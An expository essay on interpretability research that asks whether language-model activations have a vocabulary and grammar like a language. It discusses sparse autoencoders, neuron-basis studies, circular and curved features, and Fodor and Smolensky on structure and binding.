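# Whether a neural network's internal states are a language that can be written out in words

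## Activations, tokens and the claim that one can be written in the other

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. It turns each piece into a list of numbers and works only on those numbers, changing them through many rounds of multiplication and addition. The last list determines which piece is likely to come next. The lists in the middle are the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a human brain and says they encode Claude's thoughts.

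Several methods now turn activations into English sentences, and the people who build them tend to describe this as translation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present their system as a way of translating vectors (lists of numbers) into natural language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* describes the vectors that a model could pass to itself instead of words as a new "language". The name for this language, neuralese, became a research term in 2017 through work on translating the messages of artificial agents.

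Taken literally, this way of talking implies that an activation is like a sentence in a foreign language, with a vocabulary and a grammar, and that researchers lack only a good dictionary. This may be wholly or partly right. It may also be misleading, because activations may not be a language at all, even though English can still describe them.

### From tokens to vectors and back

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list might include "cat" as a single token, while "unthinkable" is split into "un", "think" and "able". Each token has a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model, often several thousand. The model first looks up the row for each token in the text. At this stage, "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Paris Hilton,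 because the surrounding text hasn't affected it yet.

Context arrives through the layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Each of its parts, or heads, assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors there by learned matrices, and adds them up in proportion to the weights. In "The capital of France is", a head at work on "is" can in this way fetch something from the vector at "France". The feed-forward block works on one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. If *h* is the vector at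 some position when it enters a layer, then:

*h*(middle) = *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*h*(next) = *h*(middle) + feed-forward(*h*(middle))

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replace it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the state after any layer as the starting vector plus every update so far, and describes the stream as the only channel through which the network's components communicate. Unlike a written sentence, which shows each of its words, a sum doesn't show the terms that went into it. For example, 7 could be 3 plus 4 or 5 plus 2. If an activation has parts, a later layer or a researcher has to recover them from the total.

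After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for each token on the list. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

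### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such networks, mostly describes activations in terms of features. Ferrando and colleagues note that no definition of "feature" is universally accepted. Here, it means a pattern in activations that tracks some property of the input or of the model's processing, such as one that appears whenever the text is in French.

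The pattern is often a direction. An activation with *d* numbers is an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, and we can measure how far it extends in any direction. For instance, the activation for "a delightful film" should extend further along a sentiment direction than the activation for "a tedious film".

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each property, where each weight is the degree to which the input has that property. The classic example comes from word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues studied in 2013. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between the vectors for "Madrid" and "Spain" therefore behaves like a direction for "capital of".

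A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a model that has learned from much of the written record presumably needs more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to a set accuracy.

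A single number can store two features. If each feature is either on (1) or off (0), the number can be the first minus the second. Then 1 means that only the first is on, −1 means that only the second is on, and 0 normally means that neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because that also gives 0. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand. However, the decoder has to treat positive and negative values differently, which makes it non-linear. The best linear decoder accounts for only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear method can therefore miss a feature that the activation encodes almost perfectly.

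Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a decoder can recover it exactly. When all three are equally active, the arrows sum to zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder or translator can tell the two states apart.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It learns many more than *d* directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty pushes most features to zero. The activation at "Bridge" in a travel guide might become a large amount of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, a smaller amount of a "tourist sight" feature and a remainder. A person or another model has to supply these labels, usually by looking at the texts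 on which each feature is most active.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects activations from inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A sentiment probe, for example, learns from the activations for positive and negative sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but as Ferrando and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model uses the information. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task on its own.

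Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction in the residual stream and observe what the model writes. In a 2023 experiment by Tigges and colleagues, subtracting the sentiment direction was enough to make a model generate text of the opposite sentiment.

Someone who says that an activation "contains" the idea of Paris could mean quite different things. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim. The first and lowest is that some decoder does better with the activation than without it. The second is that a decoder of a stated kind reads the feature accurately. The third is that the direction itself has been found. The fourth is that the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation, and the fifth is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the expected route. The sixth and highest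 is that an account of the feature correctly predicts cases that nobody fitted it to. People who describe an activation in English usually don't specify which level they mean.

The theory behind these tools is also less well established than its wide use suggests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, acknowledges that the theory of features and superposition has been little tested, and says it is plausible that some features occupy higher-dimensional shapes rather than single lines.

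### Why language is the natural guess

People have good reasons to compare a language model's internal states to a language that don't apply to a network that steers a car. Developers train a language model on text to predict the next token. Because its input and output are both words, people may suppose that its internal states are something like words too.

The residual stream provides a more technical reason. Because every layer adds to the same vector, the vector in the middle of the network has the same width as the final one, so one can apply the unembedding matrix to it early. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes treating the state at any layer as though it were the output of the last layer and seeing which tokens score highest. These tokens often make sense, but the result is still a ranked list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that both this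 technique and sparse autoencoders can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed set.

None of this shows that the activations between input and output have the form of text. The last vector has to contain enough information to score possible next tokens, but a token such as "the" reveals very little of what the vector holds. *Reflections on Neuralese* says that almost all the information in the last layer is lost when a token is chosen. A model that predicts sentences about France well has presumably learned something about France, so training on text is good evidence of what activations are about, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network stores what it has learned.

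*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a strategy built on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Its inputs and output were symbols, but the computation between them was closer to trigonometry than to a sentence. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect, and then described it in English with some formulas.

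### Three claims inside one idea

The clock-arithmetic network already pulls apart things that the word "translation" runs together. The idea that activations are a language which people can write out in words contains three claims:

1. **Structure.** Activations have the structure of a language.
2. **Expressibility.** Whatever activations represent, natural language can express.
3. **Method.** Some existing method does express it correctly.

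A state can be expressed in words even if it has no linguistic structure. The height of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, represents the temperature of the room. The column has no word-like parts that keep their meaning from one reading to the next. Still, the sentence "It is 21 degrees in here" reports what the thermometer shows, to whatever precision one cares to give.

Readable output is not evidence of structure in the activation. A verbaliser, meaning any method that takes an activation and produces free text about it, generally writes grammatical English because a language model does the writing. It would do so whether or not the activation was structured like a sentence.

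A system could also have the structure of a language, with words and rules, without being fully expressible in a human one, because some of its words might stand for things that no human language has a term for. Sharkey and colleagues cite the prediction of protein structures from sequences, which networks do well and people cannot do, as a sign that networks may represent things about the world that we don't currently know.

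The claim about method, that an existing method correctly expresses everything activations represent, is the most demanding in practice. If it were true, activations could be written out in words, but the failure of every present method would not prove that they can't be, since better methods may come. Anthropic reports that its natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in text and a second must rebuild the activation from that text alone, sometimes invent details. In one case, the description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not include it. This error is easy to catch by checking the original text, but an equally fluent error about the model's internal reasoning would be much harder to find.

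The thermometer example illustrates a standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is the condition in the world that it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" for both, sometimes for a direction in activation space and sometimes for what is represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The structure claim is about the vehicle, or form, while the expressibility claim is about the content.

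A representation can be simpler in form than in content. The thought that John smokes has two obvious parts, John and what he does, but Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) point out in *The best game in town* that even a very simple neural network can represent it with a single node that has no internal structure. Finding that an activation represents a complex fact therefore doesn't show that it contains a complex expression.

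### What would make activations a language

An activation is a list of numbers, but so is a text file, so this is not evidence for or against the structure claim. The claim depends on how the numbers divide up and combine, and the most careful work on that question concerns human minds. The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in the 1970s, holds that people think in a mental language distinct from any spoken language. To argue about it, philosophers and psychologists had to say what would make an inner state language-like, and two of their requirements also apply to networks.

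A language needs a stock of reusable units with stable meanings. "Louise" names the same person in "Louise called Abdel" and in "Abdel called Louise". The units must also be separable. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, compare the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of one. Deleting "red" from the phrase leaves "a dog", but in the picture the same patch shows both the red and the dog. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider a system without stable units, in which the symbol for green changes its identity depending on whether an apple or a pen is beside it. To meet this requirement, an activation would need patterns that recur across many inputs, mean the same thing each time, and can be removed one by one.

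The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the core commitment of the view as compositionality, which means having rules by which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" have the same parts but report different events. Adding the vectors for "Louise", "called" and "Abdel" would not distinguish them, because addition gives the same result in any order. The activation would also have to encode who did the calling.

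Activations that passed both tests would be a language in a fairly weak sense. Many philosophers require more of a language, above all logical words such as "not", "or" and "if". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six marks: separable parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates that apply to subjects, logical operators, automatic use in inference, and abstract content. They do not require all six. The marks tend to occur together, and a format is more language-like the more of them it has. They accept that maps arguably have compositional structure, so composition alone cannot settle whether a format is a language.

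Besides language, a representation can take the form of a map, a picture or a continuous magnitude. A map represents by arrangement, so distances between marks correspond to distances between places. A picture represents by resemblance, and each region shows several properties of the corresponding part of the scene at once. A continuous magnitude represents by amount, with more of one thing standing for more of another, as in a thermometer.

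Language models offer some evidence for at least the first of these. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on a study of models trained only on text, in which the relations among the vectors for colour words partly matched the similarities people see among the colours, much as the relations among points on a map match those among places. But a map-like result in one domain does not carry over to the next. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models relational reasoning tasks and found an organisation that they call analogous to a cognitive map. However, the models stored relationships mainly as links between pairs of items, which they combined when needed, rather than as positions in a single coordinate system.

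A network also does not have to use one format throughout. Fodor himself allowed that a mind could have both image-like and sentence-like representations, and an activation with several thousand dimensions has room for both.

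## Whether activations have a vocabulary

An English dictionary lists a definite set of words whose meanings stay much the same from one use to the next, and it covers nearly every word on an ordinary page. Activations would have a vocabulary if they had a fixed set of units that kept their meanings across contexts and together accounted for the whole activation. Researchers have tried using single neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features as these units.

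### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block, just after the non-linear function. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The block multiplies this vector by the neuron's current value and adds the result to the residual stream. Neurons pass the inventory test because a model's designers decide how many neurons it has.

Neurons are also more plausible as natural units than the individual numbers of the residual stream. Someone could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves the same way, so no single axis there is special. Rotating the neuron axes would change what the non-linear function does, because that function acts on each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the neuron axes a privileged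 basis for this reason.

Many neurons lack a single stable meaning because they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, which was the usual explanation for this. Suppose two neurons take the values 1 and 1 for a cat, and 1 and −1 for a car. The first neuron responds to both because the two features don't line up with individual neurons, but the features are at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition.

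### Dictionaries that change with their size

Interpretability researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction can have a stable effect, as the sentiment direction does, but an activation space contains infinitely many directions, so someone has to choose which ones belong in the vocabulary. A researcher who looks for a sentiment direction has already chosen sentiment, and a researcher with other questions would find other directions.

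Sparse autoencoders learn their features in training, without anyone naming concepts in advance, so many hoped they would settle whether activations have a vocabulary. However, the researcher still chooses how many features are in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the features change with that number. In what is called feature splitting, a feature for punctuation marks in a small dictionary may become separate features for question marks, full stops and commas in a larger one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the dictionary then loses the general concept of a punctuation mark, which the model might use.

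In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a true vocabulary would have to be the only one possible, leave nothing out, and have no entries that break into smaller ones. They call units that meet all these conditions canonical.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller dictionaries were missing anything by adding features to them from larger ones. It used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Some added features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Many others made it worse because they were versions of features the smaller dictionary already had, so the sum counted the same information twice.

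To check whether a sparse autoencoder's features can be broken into smaller ones, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The training penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as arrows of length 1 at right angles. The activation for a blue square is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary with separate entries for blue and square needs one unit of each, a total strength of 2. A dictionary with a single entry for "blue square" needs only 1.41 units, so the penalty is smaller. Covering three colours and three shapes this way takes nine entries instead of six, and a large dictionary has room for them. A bigger dictionary can therefore end up with entries for combinations instead of for the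 simplest units.

Splitting also makes meanings less stable. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for "lion".

### Dictionaries that change with the run

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random numbers that training starts from. They paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other and measured how closely the two directions agreed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if it scored at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activation.

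By this rule, two runs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features still occurred in only one run. Some of these features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run was almost unrelated to it.

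Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap in a larger experiment. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly all of them and about 10 per cent in almost none. The smaller dictionaries and looser matching rule probably explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

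Removing a few stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of automatic descriptions of unstable features, against 11 per cent for stable features. The features look like a core vocabulary plus a set of spelling fragments that varies from run to run. Training on ten times the usual data still left about 8 per cent of features unstable.

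The core comes with a loss of coverage. A standard measure of coverage is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. Gerasimov and colleagues' main autoencoders had an FVE of 0.89. In an older design, only 0.3 per cent of features were unstable, but its FVE was 0.83 with about the same number of features active at once.

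Even 0.89 is too high an estimate of how much of the model's work the dictionary captures. EleutherAI, a research group, cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose to that of a model trained with 90 per cent less compute. The variance that a dictionary leaves out evidently includes information that the model uses.

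### The case for neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread the evidence. Two results from 2023 had seemed to count against neurons. In one, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. In the other, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

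Cammarata's new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two poles. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, which contains the cat-and-car neuron, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 per cent after retraining.

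On this view, much of what looks like a jumble of meanings is one meaning that has broadened. One neuron started out responding to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". English words broaden too, as when "mouse" came to cover a computer device that looked a little like the animal. But this broadening also makes the 90 per cent figure less definite. Weak responses bring in more distant associations, so the figure depends on how strong a response has to be before it counts, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

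*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron by what it adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work mostly defined a neuron's meaning by the inputs that make it respond. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

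The "John" neuron stands for the same name each time but not the same person, so it is more like the word "John" than the idea of a particular John. This supports the vocabulary view fairly well, although a neuron in the middle of a calculation may not have an output that matches a word so easily.

Neurons used to compare badly with learned features partly because earlier comparisons measured the output of the feed-forward block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, and needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, they set every neuron outside a chosen group to its average value and checked whether the model still rated the right verb as more likely. With a better method for choosing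 the group, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour on this test almost perfectly, which is similar to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed.

Sparsity across ordinary text is harder to judge. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron values in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. This model sends each token through a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the test did not change one block that is always on. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number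 of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of these neurons has a clear meaning, a description that lists 286,000 of them for every token would be too long to read.

Neurons also don't cover everything in an activation, because they account exactly for what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream but not for what the attention blocks add. And since the stream is a running total, someone who has only the vector can't tell which neurons contributed to it. Neurons are therefore better candidates for a vocabulary for describing what a model adds to its activations than for one that can be read off them.

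The two approaches may be more similar than they look. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

### Circles and curves

Every candidate so far is a separate item that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but some features don't have this form. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent weekdays and months as circles, whose geometry plays a part in modular (clock-face) arithmetic (recounted in *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026).

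A circle suits the task. The days can be numbered from Monday, 0, to Sunday, 6, and placed around the circle, each a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) after the one before. Going forward three days then means turning three sevenths of a circle. From Saturday, this passes Sunday and Monday and arrives at Tuesday. The same turn works from every starting day, so the end of the week needs no separate rule.

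One can divide this circle into seven words, but the words are not independent. The arrows for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, so an activation for Monday also has a large component along the Tuesday arrow. This overlap is useful because it shows that the two days are neighbours. A list of seven labels omits it, so someone who had only the labels could not work out what comes three days after Saturday.

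Activations can also be split into parts in more than one way. With three arrows 120 degrees apart, any point on a circle can be rebuilt by scaling and adding at most two of them. This remains true if all three are rotated together by any angle. Two training runs may therefore find different sets of arrows without either being wrong.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain the unstable features, using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in run after run. The features they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though they located the plane itself fairly consistently. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs occupied similar regions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this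 explains every unstable feature. Where it does, the region is a property of the model, but the particular features that serve as words for it depend on the autoencoder's training run.

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines all break at about the same width. To predict the next line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each sparse-autoencoder feature is active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap along the curve.

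Cutting such a curve into stretches is like dividing people into "young", "middle-aged" and "old". The boundaries could go elsewhere, and a larger dictionary can use more of them, so the splitting need not end at a smallest unit. The labels also omit where a point lies within its stretch. The relative strengths of two neighbouring features can recover that position, but then the information depends more on an amount, as in the thermometer, and less on the choice of word.

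English can express what the curve represents, since "The line has 42 characters so far" states it exactly. The curve is a problem mainly for the claim that activations have the structure of a language, and hardly affects whether their content can be put into English.

It need not be a problem for interpretability either. A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that the important property is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. That may well be right, but the circle is a shape with positions on it, which is closer to a map than to a list of words.

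### Whether the words have definitions

A reader can learn from a good definition when to use a word. EleutherAI tested whether the short English descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "adverbs that express frequency", work as definitions.

An autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active in an activation and how strongly, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. EleutherAI proposed replacing the encoder with a language model that is given only the text and the English descriptions of the features, and has to predict which features are active and how strongly. If the descriptions contained everything that mattered, the decoder would produce nearly the same activation and the original model would behave as before.

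The autoencoder came from layer 11 of Gemma 2 9b and had about 131,000 features, of which around 50 were active at a time. Llama 3.1 8b guessed which features were active. It identified about 42 per cent of them, and a model almost nine times as large identified only 44 per cent. The smaller model correctly ruled out about 90 per cent of the inactive features, but that still left about 13,000 false alarms, against 50 features that were active. EleutherAI estimates that the guesser would have to rule out at least 99.9 per cent of the inactive features.

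Predicting how strongly a feature was active was harder still. Even when EleutherAI gave the guesser the list of active features, its estimates of their strength had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values. It was better at identifying the most active features, which matter most to the model's output. When EleutherAI left out the inactive features and supplied the correct strengths, the guesser's choices were sometimes enough for the model to produce coherent text.

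Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, applied the whole procedure to one layer of Pythia 160M, using a transcoder and descriptions of 32,768 features. They also adjusted the guessed strengths so that their overall distribution matched the real one. The loss rose about as much as it did when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder.

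Paulo and Belrose attribute the result to descriptions that aren't specific enough. The label "punctuation marks" may fit everything that activates a feature, but also thousands of things that don't. The test therefore shows that one-sentence labels are not definitions, though better ones may be possible.

Tigges and colleagues had more success with neurons in 2026. They used AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. Given the description, a second model could tell random text from a passage in which the neuron fires with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong responses well enough to undo 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is an improvement, but the method describes one neuron at a time. A guesser that had to describe a whole layer at once would again face many more inactive units than active ones, so even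 a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

### Structure in the text or in the model

A readable feature might also tell us more about the text than about the model. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to emotion, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a readable feature that an autoencoder finds in it probably comes from the text, which keeps some of its structure as it passes through the random weights.

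Gerasimov and colleagues ran this check on GPT-2. With random weights, the features could still get high scores for their English descriptions, but far fewer of them reappeared in run after run than with trained weights.

The stronger reply comes from interventions. If a feature were only a pattern in the text, changing it inside the model should not change the output predictably. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that handle the step from city to state, and steering these groups changed the answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Models therefore use at least some of the proposed words.

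These may still not be the right words. Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, so an intervention needs a control. Even a well-controlled intervention may not show which units the model uses. Pushing an activation along a "blue square" direction should make the output both bluer and squarer, whether the model stores "blue square" as one item or "blue" and "square" as two.

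A more basic doubt is whether the coverage test is valid. In the forum notes *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the features a model computes with need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. An autoencoder is trained to find pieces that add up to the activation vector, but the features that later layers use may not add up to it. A list could then contain every one of those features and still fail to rebuild the activation.

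## Whether activations have a grammar

A vocabulary alone doesn't distinguish "The dog bites the man" from "The man bites the dog". Suppose a network represents "dog" as (2, 1), "man" as (1, 3) and "bites" as (0, 1), and represents each sentence by adding these three vectors. Both sentences come out as (3, 5), because the sum is the same in any order. Language models can usually tell who bit whom, so their activations must hold more than this sum.

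A network could have a separate item for every combination of word and position, such as "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) think this is unlikely because the network would have to learn too many items. With 10,000 nouns and ten positions, it would need 100,000. A grammar needs fewer because it combines reusable words with reusable positions. The question of how a network could combine them is known in cognitive science as the binding problem.

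### Binding a word to a role

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a general way to represent which word fills which position in a sentence. Each word has a vector, called a filler, and each position has a vector, called a role. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role binds the two together. This operation, the tensor product, produces a grid of numbers for each word. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence.

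Let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of bitten be (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. With each grid written as two rows, the sums now differ:

| | The dog bites the man | The man bites the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Biter | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (3, 3) |
| Bitten | (1, −1), (3, −3) | (2, −2), (1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1), (4, −2) | (3, −1), (4, 2) |

To find who did the biting in the first sentence, one multiplies each row of the sum by the biter role, number by number, adds the results and divides by 2. The first row gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), which is "dog". The same steps with the bitten role give (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so the result is (1, 3), which is "man".

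The reading is exact because neither role is a multiple of the other. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general rule that each role needs a matching "unbinding" vector, whose dot product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0. Here the unbinding vector for the biter is (½, ½). When roles are made of two numbers, at most two roles can each have such a vector, so a separate role for the verb would need a third number.

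A network could store the whole sentence as the single vector (3, 1, 4, −2). The pair (2, 1) doesn't appear in it, but anyone who knows the roles can recover "dog" exactly.

### The argument from systematicity

This property matters because of an older dispute about minds. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the language of thought hypothesis against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

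1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network whose states have no such parts could have one thought without being able to have the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained.
4. A network whose states do have such parts is only a way of building a language of thought, much as a chip is a way of running a program.

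Either way, neural networks would offer no alternative to the language of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the parts of a thought are present whenever the thought is, just as the word "girl" is on the page whenever the sentence "John loves the girl" is. Smolensky replied that a state can have recoverable structure without containing the parts as working pieces. The vector (3, 1, 4, −2) encodes who bit whom, and the same method covers the reverse case, but the network processes the individual numbers and never has to produce "dog" on its own. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which are merely recoverable can't cause anything, and so can't explain why thought is systematic.

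Others doubted that the real disagreement was about structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations. David Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the representational claim, that thoughts have a language-like structure, from the computational claim, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. He rejects only the computational claim, and reads the 2022 restatement by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues as a defence of the representational one.

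That restatement lists six marks of a language-like format that can be tested one at a time, so a network can have some and lack others. The mark closest to grammar is role-filler independence, which requires the representation of "dog" to be the same whether the dog bites or is bitten. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that separable parts, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human cognition poorly. If so, lacking them might not make a network any less like a person.

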